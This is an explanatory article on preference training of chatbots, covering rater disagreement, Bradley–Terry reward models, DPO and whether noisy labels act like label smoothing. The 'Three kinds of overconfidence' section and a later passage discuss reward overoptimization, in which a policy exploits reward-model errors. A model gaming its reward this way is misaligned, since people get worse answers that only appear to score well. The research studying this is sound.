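# Rater disagreement and overconfidence in models trained on human preferences

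## What is the claim, and how does preference training work?

Preference training is a stage in building a chatbot in which a language model learns from people's comparisons of answers. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and after many thousands of these comparisons the model writes more of the kind of answer that people like. Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Engineers usually treat this disagreement as a defect in the data, but it may also inadvertently keep the trained model from becoming overconfident about what raters prefer. If so, engineers who clean up the labels are also removing a safeguard.

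Raters disagreed about one comparison in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. The prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word numbered list of factors, and the other is 53 words long and amounts to "it depends on the person." *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair to illustrate disagreement about length. Suppose three of the four raters preferred the short answer.

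If raters split three to one in favor of a short answer over a long one, a model could learn that the short answer is better, or only that about three in four people would prefer it. Standard practice favors the first, stronger conclusion. Developers take the majority vote before training, so a three-to-one split is treated the same as a unanimous one.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the dissenter voted differently. If they misread the answers, the model is right to be certain about the necklace, but if they like long answers, preferences really are split three to one and the model should not be certain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare two pairs of answers in *CleanRM*. In the first, a user wants a meeting moved to 10 AM and one answer moves it to 2 PM, so raters have little reason to disagree. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy.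 The researchers accept that both of these answers are appropriate, but still assume a single true preference and treat votes against it as noise. Zhang and colleagues, however, conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a pipeline that begins with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. Developers then collect comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. They sample two answers to a prompt, show them to a rater and record the rater's choice as a label. The prompt, the two answers and the label make a preference pair. The survey's running example is a pair of answers, from two models, to the question of who is president of South Africa. One model names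 Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, and the rater chooses the second answer.

To learn from such records, developers need a rule connecting the quality of answers to people's choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

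Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the answers, $r(x,A)$ is a score for answer $A$, and $A \succ B$ means that a rater prefers $A$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores, $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, into the probability that a rater prefers $A$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 4.6 gives about 99%. No finite gap gives 100%. The gap equals the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the preference probability, the share of raters who would prefer $A$.

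The formula makes the strong assumption that everyone judges quality on the same scale. Two equal groups of raters with strong and opposite preferences produce the same 50% as raters with no preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists differences between annotators among the ways real preferences violate the model, along with cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

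The scores come from a reward model. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and large when the order is wrong.

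If many raters label the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose $A$, the average loss on the pair is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the score gap. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, meaning that the predicted probability matches the split. Widening the gap further raises the loss on the dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the majority labels. If the raters are unanimous, no dissenting labels offset the reduction, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

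When a dataset has only one label per pair, only similar pairs with the opposite label can limit the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. A reward model large enough to memorize each label separately can widen every gap without limit, regardless of how the raters would have judged the pair as a group.

Next, developers train the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy. The aim is high scores without straying far from the starting point:

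$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ gives each answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the average is over prompts and the answers that the policy writes. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and it is zero when they agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the policy doesn't settle on a single high-scoring answer.

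This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Lowering $\beta$ therefore greatly increases the effect of a score gap. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap multiplies them by about 22,000.

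Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to get a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO. Solving for the score gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. Substituting what is left into the reward model's loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

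Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss as reward modeling, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores. Developers can run it on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Each pair is weighted by how wrongly the policy currently ranks its two responses. This weight shrinks as the preferred response's log-ratio rises above the other's, but it never reaches zero.

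Disagreement thus affects a DPO policy directly, whereas in the longer pipeline it affects the policy through a reward model. DPO's loss also has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and Raheja and Pochhi note that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. They offer this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than the longer pipeline.

### Who supplies the labels now

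The feedback no longer comes only from people. Liu and colleagues describe two extensions of the method: feedback from AI models, and verifiable rewards, where a program checks something like the answer to a math problem. Human preferences still matter a good deal. Pan and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that reinforcement learning from human feedback is the predominant way to align language models and that it underpins the post-training of GPT-6, Claude 5 and GLM-5, though they were writing from outside the companies that make those models.

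Mixtures of human and AI labels are common too. The method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) collects human labels for a selected set of pairs, uses AI labels for the rest, and trains one policy on both with DPO. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the danger in such mixtures as any gap between the AI judge's preference probability and the human one. The worrying case here is a judge that is more decisive than people are. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they had a language model compare answers from MultiPref. It named a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed on a preference, and on 73.8% of the pairs where they diverged. A developer who replaces raters with a judge like that loses much of the disagreement, even without choosing to clean the data. Automatically checked rewards don't involve raters, so rater disagreement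 doesn't arise.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" could mean several things here, and they need different evidence.

A reward model can be miscalibrated by being overconfident, meaning that it predicts probabilities more extreme than the raters' split. For example, it is overconfident if it predicts 98% when three raters in four prefer the short necklace answer. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score the two answers about as far apart when raters disagree as when they agree, even if every rater's label is used in training. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement among raters automatically makes a model less confident.

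A policy can collapse, putting nearly all its probability on one style of answer, even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts that raters prefer the short answer 75% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected score always gives the short answer, because that answer scores higher. Raheja and Pochhi state this as a theorem, call it preference collapse, and point out that the minority's preference disappears from the result. A KL penalty with a very small $\beta$ leads to nearly the same policy.

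A policy can also exploit errors in its reward model. If the reward model has learned to score numbered lists highly, training will produce far more of them than readers want. In this failure, called reward overoptimization, the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, so that they could measure the true score without the expense of human ratings. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning in general as a very strong optimizer that extracts every available increase in reward, including increases that come only from satisfying the checker.

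A policy can exploit a reward model without collapsing; for example, it might write in a dozen different styles and pad its answers in all of them. Exploitation can also happen when the reward model is well calibrated on the training pairs, since a model that matches the raters perfectly on those pairs can still wrongly score the unfamiliar answers that an optimized policy produces.

The confidence discussed here is about which answers people prefer. A chatbot that confidently states false facts has a different problem, which is that its expressed certainty doesn't match the truth.

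### The claim in three parts

The idea that disagreement protects the model breaks into three statements, each of which could fail by itself:

1. Disagreement among raters lowers the confidence that a model learns from their labels.
2. Lower confidence makes the resulting policy safer, meaning less prone to collapse or to exploiting its reward model.
3. Cleaning the labels undoes this and brings the overconfidence back.

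No one appears to have published the whole claim. It is a hypothesis assembled from several lines of work, most of which had other aims. The closest earlier work is *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues. Raheja and Pochhi credit it with a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic, meaning that one answer always wins. The remedy is a squared loss that sets a finite target for the gap between the two answers' scores. If unanimity causes this overfitting, some disagreement should reduce it. This inference covers most of the first statement and part of the second.

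The arithmetic also supports the first. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same log-odds optimum for DPO and shows that label noise shifts it. Some researchers produce the effect on purpose. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) penalizes overconfident reward models with label smoothing, which lowers every target of 1 by the same small amount. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) builds estimated disagreement into the training loss.

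The second statement is more doubtful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compared reward models trained on clean labels with others trained on labels containing 25% random noise, and found worse exploitation with the noise. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that DPO on unreliable comparisons is especially prone to overoptimization and needs a large $\beta$ to limit it. One explanation, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), is that reward models memorize the bad labels and the policy then exploits what they memorized. These results are the opposite of what a simple version of the claim predicts, but they don't quite settle the matter, because random flips and bad judgments differ from honest disagreement, such as a three-to-one vote.

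Pan and colleagues' cleaning method is meant to recover the loss that a reward model would have had on clean labels, where each answer has one true yes-or-no verdict. The method works on ratings of single answers, such as likes, though they illustrate it with pairs. Under a logarithmic loss, a fixed yes-or-no verdict has no finite best score, for the same reason that a unanimous pair has no finite best gap. If the third statement is right, successful cleaning of this sort should produce worse policies, but Pan and colleagues report better ones. The claim is compatible with that result only if removing real errors helped more than losing the restraint hurt, or if the other limits on training, such as the KL penalty, were providing the restraint all along.

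## How often do raters disagree, and why?

When two raters compare the same pair of answers, their rate of agreement is usually between 55% and 80%, compared with 50% if they guessed. The rate depends on the task, the raters' training and whether they can call a tie, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was designed.

### Agreement between people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired raters two summaries of a Reddit post and asked which was better. Although the researchers trained the raters, gave them feedback and dismissed the weakest, two raters agreed only 72% of the time. The most common choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice slightly more often than a single rater's choice did, at 77% against 72%.

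The researchers were not much more consistent among themselves. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the easiest, where a person had written one of the two. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed a comparison. This increase is hard to interpret because discussion exposes misreadings but also lets one colleague persuade another.

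Chat data has more varied prompts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair in MultiPref has four raters, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers, and 26% of the labels are ties. In HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset, three to five raters score each answer separately, and the difference between a rater's two scores serves as a preference. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose different winners, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. These percentages are not comparable with the 28% disagreement on summaries, because four raters form six pairings, and any one of them can disagree. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

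Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often raters use each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If raters choose each side half the time, 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. For graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", researchers often use a version with quadratic weights:

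$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one rater gives label $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between opposite ends of a five-point scale adds 16 times as much to the sum as a disagreement of one step. The weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so squared disagreement was only 27% and 39% lower than expected by chance.

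Newer studies show how much agreement depends on what raters are asked to judge. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people judging persuasiveness agreed only 56.0% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judging replies to people with dementia reached a kappa of 0.52. Agreement was higher in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which gave raters a fixed protocol for comparing pieces of reasoning. All three raters chose the same one of four labels on 70 of 100 items, for a kappa of 0.71.

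Clearer instructions can raise agreement on a single task too. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) told expert raters to focus on major errors and omissions in answers about images, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Vague instructions had evidently caused some of the disagreement, though the narrower question may also have excluded matters of taste.

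### Agreement with AI judges

AI judges agree with one another at least as often as people do. *MindTailor* (2026) compared three AI judges on emotional-support answers and found that each pair agreed on 66% to 76% of items when ties counted as a label, and on 82% to 91% of items where both judges named a winner. It cites corresponding rates of 63% and 81% for people, from Zheng and colleagues (2023). Agreement rates depend on how a study treats ties, so its method is worth checking.

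AI judges often disagree with people. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time and that a group of AI raters matched them about 64% of the time. The best judges tested by Yasunaga and colleagues matched human preferences on 68% to 69% of pairs. Some studies make AI judges look better than people because they compare the judge with the human majority, which is easier to match than an individual. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the judge matched the majority 72.0% of the time, while two individuals agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. The average majority there contained 65% of the raters, so even a judge that always sided with it would match a randomly chosen rater only about 65% of the time.

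AI judges can also be too decisive. When language models repeated medical specialists' comparisons from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), the models' ratings showed larger differences between the winning and losing tools than the specialists' ratings did. Disagreement among AI judges still gives some indication of where people disagree. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four human raters reached consensus on 62% of pairs where three AI judges were unanimous, and on 38% where the judges split. Each group had only 50 pairs, so this is modest evidence that some pairs are harder for both people and AI judges.

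### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes a server and the other imitates its command line | 20% | 22% |
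| Verbosity | The 356-word and 53-word necklace answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pot styles, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety refusals | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
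| Capability refusals | One answer declines to evaluate a garbled sum and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | A loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A number-theory answer that uses the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Errors play a part in only 14% and 24% of the cases, which is the main support for the researchers' view that disagreement mostly comes from individual taste. However, the categories describe how the answers differ, which is not quite the same as why the raters disagreed. A rater who dislikes long answers and a rater who got bored halfway through one would both produce a "verbosity" case. The coders' agreement about causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

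Some disagreement comes from slips by raters. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had two people score each answer to a set of Korean prompts from 1 to 5. The two scores differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases. Often in these cases, one rater had given several answers in a row the same score after barely looking at them, or had taken over 1,000 seconds, perhaps because they had stepped away.

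Raters also disagree when two texts are nearly equal in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) re-examines the summarization data and reports a pair on which 22 raters split 11 to 11. Both summaries are about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, in slightly different words. On another pair, all 22 raters chose the same summary because the other one garbles the story. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two texts, so a high agreement rate may just mean that the comparisons were easy.

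Raters also disagree because their tastes and values differ, for example over whether a recipe should be whimsical or whether a chatbot should discuss hitting a pet. Rating more carefully would not remove these disagreements. People with stable tastes should give the same answer when asked again, so repeating a question is a way to test whether a disagreement comes from taste.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair drawing on stored facts about them, and judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". An AI judge with access to the same facts matched users' strong preferences 59.6% of the time. The retest covers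 only 75 comparisons, and a move to "about the same" would count as a change. Still, these people disagreed with themselves about as often as the summarization raters disagreed with one another, which makes it harder to believe that stable differences in taste explain most disagreement.

### Labels without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels record no preference. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, apparently because they had no opinion but wanted to be cooperative. Other people form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

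Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no preference in 57% of cases, constructed one on the spot in 32%, was confused about the task in 9% and had a real but unsettled view in 2%. Because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, the percentages don't estimate how common each cause is in preference data as a whole. The researchers also accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question about one's preferences, and that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

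Raters who consistently disagree may be interpreting the instructions differently rather than expressing different tastes. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own choices when asked again, but better instructions might reduce their disagreement.

How confident a model should be depends on why raters disagree. Disagreement caused by a rater's mistake is noise, but disagreement can also show that people have different preferences, or that the two answers are about equally good and either will do.

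When raters have no preference, their labels may still lean one way. Random labels would push a model's prediction toward 50%, which seems harmless when the prompt is a greeting. But in a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters scored prompts as about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing those raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

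### From disagreement to a flip rate

It is tempting to read 28% disagreement as a 28% error rate. Suppose that every pair has a correct winner and that each rater independently records the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them flips, so the disagreement rate $D$ is

$$D = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}$$

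If raters disagree 25% of the time, the implied flip rate is about 15%. A flip rate of 25% would produce 37.5% disagreement. The summarization raters disagreed 28% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 17%.

This calculation assumes the same flip rate on every pair. If raters are instead always right on half of the pairs and toss a coin on the other half, they still disagree 25% of the time, but their average flip rate is 25%. The voting result is rough evidence that the summaries are closer to a uniform flip rate. The majority of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time. A uniform flip rate would give about 78%. If all the disagreement came from coin tosses, voting wouldn't help and the figure would stay at 72%.

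The same votes would appear if nobody made a mistake and 17% of people sincerely preferred the other summary, so counting votes from different people can't separate error from taste. It also can't detect errors that raters share. If every rater overrates long answers, they will agree with each other and still be wrong.

Papers on noisy preference data commonly quote noise rates of 20% to 40%. One way to get such a figure is to subtract the agreement rate from 100%. This turns 72% agreement into 28% "noise", which overstates the flip rate under the simple model. Another way is to count how often raters disagree with experts, which gives about 30% for the human raters in the study by Yan and colleagues. This assumes the experts are right, but the researchers who judged summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the subset they had labeled most.

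*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* provides another estimate, using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Dividing the number of flags by the number of samples gives 39.0% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, 47.8% for SHP, which comes from online forums, and 3.6% for HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were really wrong, they would be only slightly more accurate than random labels.

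A flag shows only that the classifier predicted a different label. The label may be wrong, the pair may be contested, or the classifier may be poor. The low figure for HelpSteer doesn't show that raters would agree, because each answer received only one rating and agreement couldn't be checked directly. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave a very similar task to several raters per answer, and the first round of helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of only 0.465.

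### How disagreement reaches the training file

Disagreement among raters can limit a model's confidence only if the training labels record it. In the earlier necklace example, three raters preferred the short answer and one preferred the long one.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. A developer who does this has a 75% chance of recording a win for the short answer. Over many similar pairs, dissenting labels appear in about the right proportion, but nobody can tell which pairs were contested. *ResponseRank* imitates this practice by drawing one of MultiPref's four labels at random for each pair.

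When three of four labels favor the short answer and one favors the long, majority voting leaves a single hard label for the short answer. A developer can instead keep all four labels, which for the standard loss is equivalent to a soft label of 75% for the short answer.

Nvidia goes further and drops contested pairs from its preference datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five raters to score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar scores for each pair and discarded the pair if those scores spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. They then averaged the three scores and excluded every pair whose average rounded to zero, another 22%.

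Because the scale has no zero, the only opposing scores within two points of each other are −1 and 1, and any mix of three such scores has an average that rounds to zero. The raters therefore agree on the better response in every pair that survives with three scores. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second because the filters removed disagreement from the data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to the reward-model training data from a collection of over 40,000 pairs. They report a kappa of 0.890 and partly credit the filtering.

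The rules can treat similar disagreements very differently. If two raters slightly prefer the short necklace answer and one slightly prefers the long one, the pair is too contested to use. If a fourth rater also slightly prefers the short answer, the single dissent counts as an outlier, and the pair goes into the training file as a unanimous win for the short answer.

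## Do noisy labels act like label smoothing in classifiers?

A reward model is a two-class classifier, but most evidence on how noisy labels affect a model's confidence comes from image and short-text classifiers. In those experiments, noisy labels limit confidence much as label smoothing does, as long as the model cannot memorize them. Unlike smoothing, real disagreement lowers confidence specifically on the items that divide people.

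### What label smoothing does

A classifier normally trains on hard labels, which give the correct class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. As with a unanimous pair, nothing stops the score of the correct class from rising. Label smoothing creates a stopping point by moving a little of the target to the other classes:

$$y^{\text{smooth}} = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{K}$$

Here $y$ is the hard label, written as a list of zeros with a single 1, $K$ is the number of classes and $r$ is the smoothing rate. With three classes and $r = 0.3$, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With two classes and $r = 0.1$, a target of 1 becomes 0.95.

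Label smoothing comes from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They worried that a model which learns to give full probability to every training label becomes too confident and does worse on new images. They also described smoothing as the average effect of randomly changing labels during training. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) reports a small gain in accuracy, around 0.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The method spread anyway, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical smoothing rate for language models.

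Smoothing has a clearer effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, summarizes two earlier findings. Müller and colleagues (2019) found that smoothing improves calibration by preventing overconfident predictions. But Xia and colleagues (2025) found that smoothing lowers the top score more when the prediction is correct than when it is wrong, which makes confidence a poorer guide to which predictions to trust.

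### Why a flipped label is a smoothed label on average

Suppose the correct label is class 1 and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$. If the model gives class 1 a probability of $q$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = -(1-\varepsilon)\log q - \varepsilon\log(1-q)$$

When the labels of class 1 examples flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the expected loss equals the loss on one soft label that gives class 1 a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. Smoothing two classes at rate $r$ gives the correct class a target of $1 - r/2$, so a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ is equivalent in expectation to a smoothing rate of $2\varepsilon$. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) states that "label smoothing is label noise applied in expectation".

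The average loss is lowest at $q = 1-\varepsilon$, for the same reason that a three-to-one split among raters makes 75% the best prediction. The flip rate therefore caps the log-odds that a model should predict:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Flip rate | Equivalent smoothing rate | Best prediction | Cap on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | none |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 95% | 2.94 |
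| 0.10 | 0.2 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.10 |

Flipping the first 5% of labels lowers the cap on the score gap from infinity to 2.94, while raising the flip rate from 5% to 25% lowers it by only another 1.84. Although these numbers are small, the cap matters in a policy because a small $\beta$ magnifies every score gap.

The arithmetic also shows how random errors differ from honest disagreement. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the first answer and a random flip then reverses some of their labels, the recorded share is

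$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random label flips move every pair toward an even split by the same factor. At a flip rate of 10%, the expected share of labels favoring the majority choice falls from 100% to 90% on a unanimous pair and from 75% to 70% on a pair split three to one. In log-odds, the unanimous pair falls from infinity to 2.20, while the contested pair falls only from 1.10 to 0.85. Random errors therefore limit the model's confidence mainly on pairs where raters would have agreed, while genuine disagreement limits it only on contested pairs.

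### When the labels are already too noisy

If noise already smooths the labels, deliberate smoothing on top of it may be too much. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out when this happens. Let $r^*$ be the smoothing rate that would work best on clean labels. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the rate that produces the same average target is

$$r_{\text{opt}} = \frac{r^* - 2\varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

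At $\varepsilon = r^*/2$, the noise alone provides the best amount of smoothing, so the best additional amount is zero. For larger $\varepsilon$, the formula gives a negative smoothing rate, which sharpens the labels. With three classes and a rate of −0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1).

Preference data is probably well past this point. If all the disagreement among the summarization raters were error, their flip rate of about 17% would be equivalent to a smoothing rate of 0.34. If a rate of 0.1 would be best on clean labels, the formula then gives a rate of −0.36 for the noisy ones, which raises the target for the winning summary to 1.18. If the disagreement instead reflects real differences in preference, there is no label noise to correct.

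Wei and colleagues also show that negative smoothing is equivalent to loss correction when both classes have the same flip rate. Loss correction is a standard way to adjust the training loss for a known amount of noise, and engineers who use it are deliberately removing the cap on confidence.

Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing some labels with wrong ones. With 20% of labels wrong, smoothing raised accuracy from 85.1% to as much as 88.9%. With 40% wrong, the best gain was smaller, from 80.4% to 82.1%. With 60% wrong, every positive smoothing rate they tried lowered accuracy, from 75.3% to as little as 73.2%, whereas strong negative smoothing raised it to 77.4%.

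These noise levels don't carry over to preference pairs. With ten categories and 60% of labels wrong, the correct label is still far more common than any other because the errors are spread over nine alternatives. With only two answers, flipping 60% of the labels would make the wrong answer more common. On Splice, a small benchmark dataset, smoothing stopped helping at a much lower noise rate. At 10% noise, no positive smoothing rate improved on the 94.8% accuracy achieved without smoothing. At 40%, the strongest smoothing lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 76.0%.

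Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, also added label noise to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When wrong labels were spread evenly over the other classes, they got the best results from smoothing at rates of 0.8 or 0.9, far above the usual 0.1. Yet methods that push a model toward high confidence also beat ordinary training. They argue that extreme smoothing keeps the network's weights close to their starting values, so it learns less of everything, including the errors. High confidence helps by making the loss less sensitive to labels to which the model already assigns low probability. Better accuracy under noise is therefore poor evidence that a model has become less overconfident.

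### The model must not memorize the labels

Flipping labels at random is equivalent to label smoothing when averaged over many draws of a label. *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) describes the setting this theory assumes, in which training uses a fresh noisy label each time an example comes up. Preference data usually has one fixed label per pair, and training reuses it on every pass through the data.

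Suppose everyone would agree on each of 1,000 pairs, but 10% of the labels are flipped. If the flips are redrawn on every training pass, each pair has the right label 90% of the time, so the model minimizes its training loss by giving the right answer a probability of 90%. If the labels stay fixed and the model can tell the pairs apart, it minimizes its loss by giving the labeled winner a probability of nearly 100%. The noise then doesn't lower its confidence on the 900 correctly labeled pairs, and the model is confidently wrong about the other 100. Lu and colleagues note that deep networks trained directly on noisy data end up fitting the wrong labels along with the right ones.

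Memorization isn't inevitable, though. A model trained for only one pass through the data uses each label once, so a fixed label has the same effect as one redrawn on every pass. Labels can also be averaged across similar examples. Wei and colleagues point out that the noisy labels of many similar inputs together form a smoothed distribution. They trained a network to separate two rings of points in a plane, and it became less confident when they flipped 40% of the labels. Each point had many close neighbors, some with the opposite label. It is harder to say how many close neighbors a preference pair has, since prompts vary so much and a large language model can pick up on small differences between them.

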